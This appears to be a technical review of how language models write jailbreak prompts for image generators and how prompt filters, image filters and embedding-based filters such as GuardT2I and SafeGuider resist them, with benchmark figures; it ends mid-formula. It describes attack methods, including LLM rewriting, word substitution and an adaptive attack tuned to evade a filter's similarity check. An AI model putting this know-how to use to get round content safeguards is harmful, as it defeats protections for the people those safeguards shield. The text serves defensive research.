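# Defences against jailbreak prompts written by language models for image generators, and why attack papers often propose none

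## How image generators are guarded, and what changes when a language model writes the prompt

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Flux or the image tool inside ChatGPT, produces an image from a written description called a prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's tools alone produce 4 billion images a week. Providers place safeguards around or inside these models to prevent certain pictures, including sexual imagery, graphic violence, hateful material and convincing fakes of real people. Some users try to get past the safeguards by rewording a request, which researchers call jailbreaking. An adversarial prompt is one altered so that it passes the safeguards and still produces a prohibited image.

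Rewording a prompt to get past safeguards once took a person a lot of time or an optimisation program a lot of computation. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, can now do it automatically and in ordinary prose. Researchers have responded with new defences, but they have also published attacks, often without proposing a countermeasure. Judging either kind of work requires knowing roughly how a prompt becomes a picture, because each safeguard acts at a particular point in that process.

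### From prompt to image

Most of the research concerns diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) note that researchers test most attacks and defences on Stable Diffusion because its code is open and many platforms run it.

The prompt first goes through a text encoder, which turns words into numbers. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. This encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), adds a marker at each end, and pads the result to 77 positions. It then computes 768 numbers for each position. The resulting 77 × 768 table is the prompt's embedding, and the rest of the model receives only this table.

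The picture itself begins as random noise. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, and a neural network removes a little noise from the latent at each step. The network estimates the noise twice, once with the embedding and once without, and the model then exaggerates the difference between the two estimates:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, t) + \eta\,[\epsilon(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon(z_t, t)]$$

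Here $z_t$ is the latent at step $t$, $c$ is the embedding, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the text steers the image. With $\eta = 1$, the formula reduces to the estimate made with the text. $\eta$ is usually about 7.5, which pushes the image much harder toward the text. After the last step, a decoder expands the latent into a finished image.

The network learns to do this from captioned images to which its developers have added known amounts of noise. Training minimises the squared error between the true noise and the network's estimate, and this objective does not distinguish permitted pictures from prohibited ones. The output depends on the training images and the prompt's embedding. Two prompts that share few words can have similar embeddings and so produce similar pictures, but a list of banned words will not detect this similarity.

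### Three parts in a row

*JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark by Jin, Weng and colleagues for attacks on image generators, models a guarded system as three parts in sequence. A prompt filter checks the text and either blocks it or passes it to the generator, which makes an image. An image filter then checks the image, and the user receives it only if it passes.

Suppose an attacker starts from a prohibited prompt *p* and rewrites it as *p′*. By the benchmark's definition the jailbreak succeeds only if all of these hold:

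- the prompt filter passes *p′*;
- the image filter passes the image that the generator makes from *p′*;
- a judge, human or automatic, finds that image harmful;
- the image matches what *p* asked for.

The picture must match the original request, not the reworded one, so an attacker who softens a request until the picture is tame gets past the filters but gains nothing. The definition also implies that in every successful jailbreak, the image filter mistakenly passes a picture that the judge finds harmful. A perfect image filter would stop every attack, whatever the prompt. Real filters are far from perfect, and relying on them alone is wasteful because, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *AEIOU*, the provider has already paid for the whole generation by the time they run.

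Commercial services follow the same plan with some additions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a language model first compares the request with the company's policy and can refuse it. A separate safety model then checks all the text and images that go into the generator, including pictures the user has uploaded for editing. It also checks the output before the user sees it.

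### External and internal defences

External defences leave the generator unchanged. They include prompt filters, image filters and systems that rewrite a risky prompt before the generator receives it. Internal defences change the generator's own computation. Concept erasure, for instance, alters a model's weights so that it no longer depicts a chosen subject, while Safe Latent Diffusion keeps the weights and steers the denoising steps away from unsafe content.

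Internal defences and external filters both have drawbacks. Wang and colleagues observe that most companies prefer detection, because modifying a model can lower the quality of its images. Qi and colleagues found that several internal defences made models produce images that didn't match harmless prompts. External filters avoid this problem, but they usually respond to a suspicious prompt with a refusal or a black image, which is harsh on someone who merely phrased a prompt carelessly.

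Erasing a concept requires the model's weights, so only the developer can apply this defence to a closed commercial model. Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can run them without the filters, but an internal defence such as concept erasure is part of the download.

The line between the two families is not always clear. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) instead sorts defences by position, as input-side, model-level or output-side. *InGuard* (2026) contrasts an outer guardrail with an inner one. The outer guardrail classifies the prompt and the finished image. The inner one classifies the generator's own embedding of the prompt, suppresses harmful directions in it, and inspects the latent partway through denoising. Qi and colleagues count the filter GuardT2I as external, although it also works from the embedding. Their usage is more convenient for comparing the drawbacks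 of defences, because a filter of this kind needs access to the text encoder but does not alter the pictures it lets through.

### Three kinds of automatic adversarial prompt

Programs that write adversarial prompts differ in what they change. Some, of which SneakyPrompt is the standard example, substitute words by search. They keep most of a request and look for words to replace the ones that trigger a filter. The resulting prompts are partly readable, and they work only if the filter does not associate the new words with the prohibited subject.

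Methods such as MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell optimise prompts against the encoder. They search for a string of tokens whose embedding is close to that of a prohibited concept, and place little or no weight on whether the string makes sense to a person, so the results tend to look like word fragments thrown together. Jin and colleagues say that Ring-A-Bell's prompts are often nonsensical and take a lot of computation to produce.

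Prompts written by language models are the most recent kind of jailbreak. The model rewrites the whole request, usually in fluent, ordinary prose, so that the prohibited subject is implied or described indirectly. *DiSCO*, a defence paper (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026), treats these attacks as harder to defend against than earlier ones because the text can get past human reviewers as well as automatic detectors.

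For a defender the change shows up first in the cheapest checks. A list of banned words has little to work with when the prompt contains none of them. A check for gibberish fares no better, and here there are measurements. The usual gibberish check relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

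where $P$ is the probability that the language model gives to each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 500 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick each token from 500 equally likely ones. The filter blocks any prompt above a chosen value.

Early results came from chatbots. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports that a perplexity filter caught every string an optimiser produced, but also flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a study of attacks hidden in emails, found that such filters also worked well against unreadable strings but poorly against attacks written in readable language.

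Perplexity filtering is, if anything, less effective for image prompts. *Erased but Exploitable* (2026) measured a mean perplexity of 4,736 for Ring-A-Bell's strings, between 569 and 653 for two sets of readable adversarial prompts, and 505 for human-written reference prompts. A threshold can easily separate Ring-A-Bell's strings from the human-written prompts, but one low enough to catch the readable adversarial prompts would also block a great many human-written ones. A separate gibberish detector did even worse, flagging 51% of the human-written prompts and only 26% to 33% of the readable adversarial ones. The reference prompts came from I2P, a collection associated with inappropriate images, so these are not false positive rates for harmless users. They do show that odd-looking text is a poor sign of an attack when people's own image prompts also look odd.

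The other difficulty is that an LLM can reword a request in seconds, while each new optimised string takes a fresh round of computation. Blocking known adversarial prompts one by one is therefore of little use, and a filter has to recognise the meaning of a request in wordings that its developers never collected. Training on older attacks may not be enough. Wang and colleagues warn that robustness against one family of attacks does not necessarily carry over to prompts made by a different mechanism.

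### How researchers measure attacks and defences

A filter's true positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful items it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly blocks. In tests by Jin and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool caught about 44% of harmful prompts (a true positive rate of 0.4383) and wrongly blocked 0.14% of harmless ones (a false positive rate of 0.0014). At OpenAI's 4 billion images a week, even that low false positive rate would mean about 5.6 million wrongly blocked requests a week, assuming one harmless request per image.

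Most filters compute a score and block whatever lies above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful prompts but also blocks more harmless ones. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The same OpenAI tool had an AUROC of 0.9333, meaning that it ranked such a pair correctly about 93 times in 100. It still missed more than half of the harmful prompts, because its threshold was set to give very few false alarms. A provider therefore cannot tell from a high AUROC how much harmful material will get through at the threshold it uses.

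The bypass rate is the share of adversarial prompts that pass every filter. The attack success rate counts only those that also produce an image judged harmful, so it can be far lower. Jin and colleagues tested 400 prohibited requests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 using DACA, an attack in which an LLM rewrites the requests. The bypass rate was 57.00% (228 prompts), but the attack success rate was 8.25% (33 prompts). In the other 195 cases, the filters let through an image that the judge did not find harmful. A plausible reason is that the indirect wording that helps a prompt pass the filters also describes the prohibited subject less clearly to the generator. A paper that reports only the bypass rate can therefore make an LLM-written attack look several times more dangerous than it is.

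Papers also define success differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. For the 8.25% figure, Jin and colleagues count harmful images that passed both filters, but they report the match with the original request separately, so the rate is looser than their formal definition of a jailbreak. In the *DiSCO* experiments, Zhang and colleagues count a prompt as successful if NudeNet, a nudity detector, flags the resulting image, even if the image has little to do with the request. OpenAI uses a stricter outcome for its deployed service, an unsafe image that reaches the user, and reports 1.09% for one of its Images 2.5 models on prompts designed to cause violations.

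A defence could bring every one of these rates to zero by returning a grey square, so papers on internal defences also measure what happens to ordinary images. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares generated images with real ones. An image-recognition network reduces each picture to a list of features, and FID compares the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of those features in the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) sets:

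$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better. If a single feature has mean 10 and standard deviation 2 in the real set, and mean 13 and standard deviation 3 in the generated set, the FID is (13 − 10)² + (3 − 2)² = 10.

The CLIP score measures how closely an image matches its prompt, which FID does not. It is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and the prompt, both computed by CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Papers often multiply it by 100. If a defence lowers the average score on harmless prompts from 31 to 28, the images may still look realistic, but they follow their prompts less closely.

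## Ordinary prompt and image filters compared: the JailbreakDiffBench study

An ordinary filter checks only the text of the prompt or the finished image. It needs no access to the generator's internals, so a provider can download one or pay for one as a service. *JailbreakDiffBench*, which Jin and colleagues presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in October 2025, compares ten such prompt filters and seven image filters. The general language models in it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024, so its results should be read alongside tests from 2026.

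### The prompts and their labels

The prompt-filter test uses 15,750 prompts. The 10,000 harmless ones come from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' Stable Diffusion prompts. Another 3,750 are harmful and cover nine categories, including sexual content, violence, copyright infringement and disinformation. Jin and colleagues took these from older research collections, 4chan, the model-sharing site Civitai and online forums. The remaining 2,000 are adversarial prompts that the MMA-Diffusion attack produced by optimisation, some with non-dictionary words removed.

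Five people labelled each item separately, and a label needed at least three votes. If no label got three, the five discussed the item until they agreed.

The annotators judged 1,708 of the 4,703 prompts in I2P (36.3%) to be safe or irrelevant to image safety, although researchers often treat this whole older set as harmful. They put a further 1,651 (35.1%) under copyright, a category that the original labels did not have. The share labelled as sexual content fell from 17.7% to 2.6%, and the share labelled as harassment fell from 13.3% to 0.1% (six prompts).

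By these labels, a perfect filter would block at most 63.7% of I2P. A researcher who counts every I2P prompt as harmful would record the rest as misses, and would give a perfect score to a filter that blocks everything. The same error inflates the scores of internal defences such as concept erasure, because they get credit for harmless images that the original model would also have made.

The annotators judged the text, whereas the creators of I2P chose prompts for their association with inappropriate images, and an innocent-looking prompt can still produce an unpleasant picture. But a test on images also supports the annotators' judgement. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, another benchmark, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that only 32% of the images generated from I2P prompts were risky, compared with 74% for their own set.

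### Four kinds of prompt filter

A word list blocks any prompt that contains a listed term, and takes about a millisecond. Small text classifiers are language models trained on labelled prompts, and they output a harmfulness score in 17 to 31 milliseconds. Commercial moderation services from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also return scores, but the image generator's provider has to send them the text. The fourth option is a general language model with written instructions. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a policy describing the nine categories and told them to answer only "SAFE" or "UNSAFE". A second version added example prompts to the policy.

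The benchmark's reported recall figures combine the 3,750 ordinary harmful prompts with the 2,000 optimised ones. The third column below covers only the ordinary harmful prompts. Its figures are calculated from the benchmark's recall for each category, weighted by the number of prompts in the category.

| Prompt filter | Recall, all 5,750 harmful prompts | Recall, 3,750 ordinary harmful prompts | False positive rate |
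|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 15.6% | 17% | 1.6% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 83.5% | 77% | 14.6% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 63.5% | 46% | 2.2% |
| Azure moderation | 32.4% | 17% | 0.24% |
| Google moderation | 75.9% | 74% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI moderation | 43.8% | 30% | 0.14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 79% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 76.6% | 69% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 89% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with examples | 86.7% | 84% | 28.7% |

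The word list misses most harmful prompts of every kind, including about 70% of the sexual ones, the category for which people usually write such lists. A list tailored to the material can do much better. Zhang and colleagues found that existing lists covered too few kinds of risk, so they wrote their own for the 14 categories of their benchmark. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it cut the share of prompts that produced a risky image from 79.0% to 11.9%, while a text classifier cut it to 17.0%. The test favours the list, because the list and the prompts came from the same team and the comparison did not count harmless prompts. The list also failed against MMA-Diffusion, whose prompts replace the listed words with invented ones.

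Most of the other filters caught optimised prompts more often than ordinary harmful ones. The DistilBERT classifier caught 98% of the raw MMA-Diffusion prompts and 95% of the cleaned-up ones, but only about 46% of ordinary harmful prompts, so including the attacks raised its overall score by more than 17 percentage points. Optimisation changes the words of a request but leaves traces of its meaning that a trained classifier can still detect.

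Recall also depends heavily on the kind of harm. OpenAI's service caught 69.7% of sexual prompts, 15.6% of disinformation and 5.1% of copyright infringement. Policy explains some of this difference, since a general moderation service has little reason to look for trademarked cartoon characters. Its 3.5% recall on harassment is harder to explain this way. GPT-4o-mini's recall varied less, from 56.2% on copyright to 97.7% on abuse, probably because its instructions named every category the benchmark scored.

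GPT-4o caught more harmful prompts than its smaller version but also blocked over half of all harmless ones. Jin and colleagues attribute this to larger models being more sensitive. The instructions probably contributed too, because they count references to famous people and requests for copyrighted artwork as unsafe. People who write prompts for Stable Diffusion often name artists whose style they want, so a model that applies these rules literally will block many ordinary requests.

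GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also lack the adjustable threshold that the classifiers and services have. Because they return one word, their AUROC is just the average of their recall and the share of harmless prompts they let through. For GPT-4o-mini that is (0.8395 + 0.8624)/2 = 0.851, whereas the 0.933 for OpenAI's moderation service covers every possible threshold. A provider who finds the service too lenient can lower its threshold, but making GPT-4o-mini less strict requires rewriting its instructions and testing again. Adding examples to the instructions halved the model's false positive rate but lowered its recall by about seven points.

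Llama Guard 3, a safety model built to check chatbot conversations, had a recall of zero, meaning it caught none of the harmful prompts. Its scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts to some extent (AUROC 0.66), which suggests a mismatch between the model and the task more than a lack of ability.

### What the error rates mean in ordinary traffic

Most people who use an image generator don't want prohibited images, so a filter handles far more harmless prompts than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful. At the benchmark's rates, GPT-4o-mini would catch about 84 of the 100 and block about 1,362 of the 9,900 harmless prompts. OpenAI's moderation service would catch about 44 harmful prompts and block about 14 harmless ones.

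Only 6% of the prompts that GPT-4o-mini blocks are harmful, compared with 76% for the moderation service. This share is called precision. If $\pi$ is the proportion of harmful prompts in the traffic, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

A filter's blocks are more often right than wrong when its precision is above one half. GPT-4o-mini reaches that threshold when harmful prompts make up about 14% of traffic, and the moderation service reaches it at about 0.3%. The benchmark's own mixture is 36.5% harmful, so a filter that blocks too readily looks far more accurate there than it would be in service. GPT-4o-mini has the higher accuracy on the benchmark, 85.4% against 79.4%, but few providers could tolerate refusing one harmless request in seven. The moderation service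 lets through 56 of the 100 harmful prompts. Which filter is better depends on what happens after a block. A filter that wrongly blocks 1,362 requests is useless if a block means refusal, but it might work well if a block only sends the prompt to a slower, more careful check.

The results also depend on the harmless prompts, which are everyday requests from DiffusionDB. A filter will usually make more mistakes on harmless prompts that look risky. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for wrongful refusals by image generators, contains 4,600 such prompts.

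*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) retested two of the filters, OpenAI's service and NSFW-Text-Classifier, on 2,216 harmful prompts from *T2I-RiskyPrompt* and 2,400 harmless ones adapted from photo captions. OpenAI's service caught 30.0% of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocked 0.21% of the harmless ones, while the classifier caught 71.6% and wrongly blocked 15.6%. Both recalls are close to those in *JailbreakDiffBench* for ordinary harmful prompts (30% and 77%) and well below its pooled figures, which is another reason to prefer the third column of the table.

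Kim and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite every prompt in five English dialects. The classifier's false positive rate rose from 15.6% to 43.75% for Chicano English and to 32.4% for African American Vernacular English. It hardly changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English. An average false positive rate can therefore hide a filter that is tolerable for most users and close to unusable for some. Random typos that moved the prompts' embeddings by the same distance had almost no effect, so the classifier was reacting to features of the dialects rather than to unfamiliar spelling in general. For OpenAI's service, the detection rate for harmful material fell by up to 4.6 percentage points in dialect. No native speakers checked the rewritten prompts, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The training data seems to be the cause, because a classifier of the same design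 that Kim and colleagues trained on equal shares of all six varieties showed no gap.

### Image filters

To test image filters, Jin and colleagues gave ten generators 1,000 harmless prompts from DiffusionDB and another 1,000 sampled from their own prompt collection. After human labelling, 6,000 harmless and 5,439 harmful images remained. GPT-4o caught the most harmful images, 86.4%, and wrongly blocked 2.9% of the harmless ones. Multihead Detector, a small classifier that works on features from CLIP, caught 53.5% and wrongly blocked 4.2%. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained for safety checks, caught 44.9% and took more than 12 seconds per image, compared with a fifth of a second for Multihead Detector. The commercial moderation services caught fewer harmful images, with Azure at 21.4% and OpenAI's service at 4.0%.

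GPT-4o wrongly blocked 54.8% of harmless prompts but only 2.9% of harmless images. An image shows much that a prompt leaves unclear, such as whether a "dark" or "twisted" scene is actually gory. The two rates are not fully comparable, though, because the instructions for images left out the copyright category.

OpenAI's 4.0% does not describe how the service performs in 2026. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested three image filters on 1,500 generated images, each labelled by at least four people. At a threshold of 0.5, OpenAI's service caught 68.6% of violent images, 30.4% of sexual ones and 14.9% of those showing self-harm. More than 93% of the images it flagged in each category were harmful. Its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.95 for all three, whereas Jin and colleagues had measured 0.50 overall, no better than guessing.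 Jin and colleagues' images covered more kinds of harm, including disinformation, but that alone can hardly explain so large a difference.

The high AUROC values imply that a lower threshold would catch many more violent, sexual and self-harm images. It would not help with hateful images or harmful stereotypes, for which the service's AUROC was 0.49 and 0.47, about chance level. Amazon's Rekognition had perfect precision on hateful images but found only 6.8% of them, and it caught no stereotypes. Giakoumoglou and colleagues counted even mildly harmful images as harmful, which lowers every filter's recall but cannot explain the chance-level AUROCs. Their annotators also agreed less on these two categories, since the same flag or costume can be hateful in one scene and innocent in another.

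Some harmful images look ordinary. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects pictures that are dangerous because of what someone can do with them, such as forged records or diagrams that make a hazardous procedure easier to follow. Of 500 such images, five dedicated safety models each caught between 1.6% and 44.0%. GPT-5.4, instructed with a general safety policy, caught 62.6%.

Zhu and colleagues then replaced the general policy with a structured check covering five harmful uses of an image, such as fabricating evidence or imitating an authority. For each use, the model answers separately whether the image contains relevant content, whether the harm is substantial and whether the visual form supports it. The image counts as unsafe if at least one use meets all three conditions and no innocent context cancels the harm. Recall rose to 90.8% with GPT-5.4 and to 80.4% with Qwen3-VL-8B,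 a small open model, at an average of 1.57 model calls per image. The small model with the structured check beat the large one with the general policy, which suggests that better instructions can matter more than a better model. But the team built its benchmark around the same five harmful uses, which gave the check an advantage it would not have on unfamiliar material. The check flagged none of the 200 harmless control images, though with a sample that small, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

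Such results also show that a provider cannot assume a filter's error rates in the developer's tests will carry over to its own traffic. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dedicated filter with 3 billion parameters that answers yes-or-no questions about whether content breaks a given rule. On three established image-safety benchmarks, it had an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 83.8%, the best of the models compared. On the images in *FVH-Bench*, it caught 44.0% of violations and raised no false alarms. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that, on social media posts judged by Bluesky's rules, policy-adaptive safety models such as Shieldstral kept a high recall but flagged too much, and that specialised safety models did no better than general-purpose ones.

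### Passing the filters without getting the picture

Besides testing the filters on individual prompts and images, Jin and colleagues attacked a complete system that used GPT-4o-mini as the prompt filter and Multihead Detector as the image filter. GPT-4o judged whether an image was harmful. They started from 400 prohibited requests, 50 from each category except copyright, and tried five attacks on each of seven generators. In two of the attacks, PGJ and DACA, a language model rewrites the request.

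| Attack | How it produces prompts | Bypass rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | LLM rewriting | 54.00–58.50% | 4.75–8.25% |
| PGJ | LLM rewriting | 49.75–52.25% | 1.75–6.00% |
| SneakyPrompt | Word substitution by search | 6.75–8.25% | 6.75–8.25% |
| MMA-Diffusion | Optimisation | 4.25–5.25% | 4.25–5.25% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Optimisation | 0.50–0.75% | 0.50–0.75% |

The LLM-written prompts, from DACA and PGJ, had by far the highest bypass rates, but their success rates were no better than that of SneakyPrompt, the older word-substitution attack. SneakyPrompt had a higher success rate than both on five of the seven generators and tied with DACA on a sixth. The gap between bypass and success rates was widest on HunyuanDiT, where 204 of PGJ's 400 prompts got an image past both filters and the judge found seven of those images harmful.

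For SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, the two rates are identical on every generator, meaning that every image that got through was harmful. An exact match in all 21 cases is odd and may partly reflect how the benchmark counted attempts. The large gap for the LLM-written prompts does not depend on this match.

Most of the images that LLM-written prompts got past the filters were harmless. Only 30% to 44% of the images from DACA's prompts, and 37% to 48% of those from PGJ's, matched the original request. The success rates in the table do not require a match, so harmful images that also match the request may be even rarer.

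The image filter partly explains the low success rates. It removes harmful images more often than harmless ones, so the images that pass are mostly harmless. If Multihead Detector caught half of the harmful images here, as it did in the separate test, DACA's highest success rate of 8.25% would have been about 18% without the filter.

GPT-4o, which judged the images, may have missed some successful attacks. People reviewed the images it had called harmful and confirmed nearly all of them, which lowered DACA's best success rate only from 8.25% to 8.00%. This review did not cover the other images. When used as an image filter, GPT-4o missed 13.6% of harmful images, and a similar miss rate here would put DACA's true rate at around 9%. Even if it had missed half of the harmful images, the rate would be about 16%, far below the bypass rate of 57%.

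A success rate of 8% per request is not negligible when a program writes the prompts. If an attacker tries ten rewordings, each with an independent 8% chance, the probability of at least one success is 57%. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests probably fail however they are worded, so 57% is an upper estimate for a typical request. It still means a provider should count repeated attempts from one account as well as judge each prompt separately.

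The attack test also shows that GPT-4o-mini is less robust than the prompt-filter test suggests. In the prompt-filter test it caught 98.5% of the raw MMA-Diffusion prompts and 87.9% of the cleaned-up ones, but all the adversarial prompts there came from optimisation. In the attack test, at least half of the LLM-written prompts passed both filters, so GPT-4o-mini caught at most about half of them, and at most 46% of DACA's. Not all of those passes were mistakes, because many of the prompts led to harmless pictures, and a filter that reads only the prompt cannot tell which ones will.

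Small classifiers have the same weakness. When Zhang and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4 behind NSFW-Text-Classifier, MMA-Diffusion did worst of the five attacks they tried, because its prompts keep a harmful meaning that the classifier detects. The attacks that use language models, especially one that relies on indirect description, produced risky images at high rates. MMA-Diffusion was highly effective against the word list, however. Developers therefore have to test a filter on LLM-written prompts to find out how well it blocks them.

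## Filters that read the model's own encoding of a prompt: GuardT2I and SafeGuider

An ordinary prompt filter checks a prompt's words, but the generator works only from the prompt's embedding. Even if an optimised adversarial prompt looks harmless or garbled, its embedding has to be close to that of an explicit request, so a filter that inspects the embedding should be able to catch it.

*GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early filter of this kind, which translates the prompt's embedding back into words. Later filters mostly classify the embedding directly, which is faster but requires labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts.

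### GuardT2I: translating the embedding back into text

The translator is a language model with 434 million parameters. Yang and colleagues took an existing model with 24 transformer blocks and added a cross-attention layer to each block. Cross-attention lets a network combine two sources of information, in this case the prompt's embedding $e$ and the language model's own working state:

$$\text{Attention}(e, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{eK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

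The layer compares the embedding with a set of keys $K$ to get matching scores. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values $V$. The factor $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range.

For training, Yang and colleagues drew 10 million captions at random from LAION-COCO, a collection of 600 million image captions. They computed each caption's embedding with the generator's text encoder and trained the language model to recover the caption from it. The training loss for a caption with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is

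$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_0, \dots, y_{t-1}; e)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_0$ is a marker that opens the text. At each position the model sees the correct earlier tokens, not its own guesses, and the loss is small when it gives the correct next token a high probability. For a ten-token caption, the loss is about 1.05 if every correct token gets a probability of 0.9, and about 6.9 if every one gets 0.5.

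The model was trained without adversarial prompts or labels for harmful and harmless text. Its training captions were unfiltered, so it also learned to describe sexual and violent scenes. Because it learned only from embeddings paired with ordinary captions, it tends to turn the embedding of a garbled adversarial prompt into the plain caption that would have produced a similar embedding.

GuardT2I then makes two checks. It blocks the prompt if the translation contains any of 25 listed words, most of them sexual. If none appears, a sentence-similarity model compares the translation with the original prompt, and GuardT2I blocks the prompt if the similarity is below a threshold. In the examples Yang and colleagues print, harmless prompts about bread, a teddy bear or the view from a porch score between 0.90 and 1.00, and adversarial prompts score between 0.01 and 0.37.

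Both steps together took 0.06 seconds on the test hardware, compared with about 18 seconds for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make an image. The filter can run during generation and stop it early, so users with permitted prompts don't wait longer.

### What the tests of GuardT2I found

Yang and colleagues tested GuardT2I on six sets of adversarial prompts. The last column of the table gives the share of harmless prompts the filter would block if its threshold were set to catch 95% of the adversarial ones.

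| Test set | Origin of the prompts | GuardT2I, AUROC (%) | OpenAI moderation, AUROC (%) | GuardT2I, false positives at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | Optimisation | 99.91 | 99.35 | 0.35% |
| MMA-Diffusion | Optimisation | 98.86 | 73.02 | 6.59% |
| P4D | Optimisation | 98.36 | 95.68 | 41.67% |
| SneakyPrompt | Word substitution by search | 97.86 | 98.50 | 6.50% |
| I2P, sexual prompts | People | 93.05 | 91.93 | 25.50% |
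| I2P, all prompts | People | 92.56 | 84.60 | 34.96% |
| Average | | 96.77 | 90.51 | 19.26% |

The paper gives the average for OpenAI's service as 91.51, but the six entries average 90.51. In one passage it also gives GuardT2I's average as 98.36, which is actually its result on P4D. More than two thirds of GuardT2I's lead comes from the MMA-Diffusion set. Over the other five sets, GuardT2I averages 96.4 and OpenAI's service 94.0, so GuardT2I has a modest advantage over a good commercial classifier.

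GuardT2I does less well on the measure in the last column than on AUROC. It would have to block about a third of harmless prompts to catch 95% of the I2P prompts. The two P4D figures are also hard to reconcile, because a filter that reaches 95% recall only at a false positive rate of 41.67% would normally have an AUROC of at most 97.9%.

Nearly all of the detection comes from the similarity check. On four of the test sets, the word list alone had an average AUROC of 59.65%, not far above guessing, while the similarity check alone had 94.60% and the two together 95.58%. GuardT2I therefore mainly detects mismatches between a prompt's wording and the meaning of its embedding.

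Yang and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how the filter works. They changed MMA-Diffusion to optimise for passing the similarity check as well as producing a prohibited image, and varied the weight on each goal. With little weight on evasion, 33% of 100 prompts passed GuardT2I, and 36% of those produced a prohibited image. With the most weight on evasion, 71% passed, but only 12.67% of those produced a prohibited image. The overall success rate was highest at an intermediate weight, at 16%. Doubling the number of optimisation steps raised it to 24% and took about half an hour per prompt.

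GuardT2I attributes the low success rates to a conflict between the attacker's two aims, producing a prohibited image and evading the filter. The embedding must have a prohibited meaning to produce the image. But the prompt passes the filter only if its wording matches that meaning and the translation of the embedding contains no explicit terms. Evading the filter therefore pulls the embedding away from the prohibited subject, and the images that did get through were visibly poorer. The argument holds for attacks that depend on a gap between text and embedding, as MMA-Diffusion does.

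Later teams that used GuardT2I as a baseline got less favourable results, and they disagree about its false alarms. Qi and colleagues found that it let through only 27.17% of harmless captions from one collection and 52.34% from COCO, a standard set of photo captions. Wang and colleagues, who also used COCO captions, measured a false positive rate of 7.8%, with a recall of 71% and an AUROC of 91.6%. The threshold is the most likely reason for the difference. A similarity threshold set slightly too high blocks any caption that the translator paraphrases loosely, and Yang and colleagues mention that rare terminology causes false alarms in this way. Wang and colleagues chose their threshold to balance precision and recall on training data.

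### SafeGuider: classifying the end marker

SafeGuider, which Qi and colleagues presented at the CCS security conference in 2025, relies on the end-of-sequence marker that CLIP, the text encoder in Stable Diffusion, adds to every prompt. It does not translate anything. Because each position can draw information only from earlier ones, this marker is the first that can take in the whole text. Qi and colleagues checked that it does so on two collections of prompts, one harmless and one adversarial. In every prompt, the marker drew on the other tokens more than any other position did.

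They then measured how far apart different kinds of prompt lie at this position. Maximum mean discrepancy compares two sets of vectors by asking whether vectors from the same set resemble each other more than vectors from different sets do. With a similarity function $k$, it is

$$\text{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)]$$

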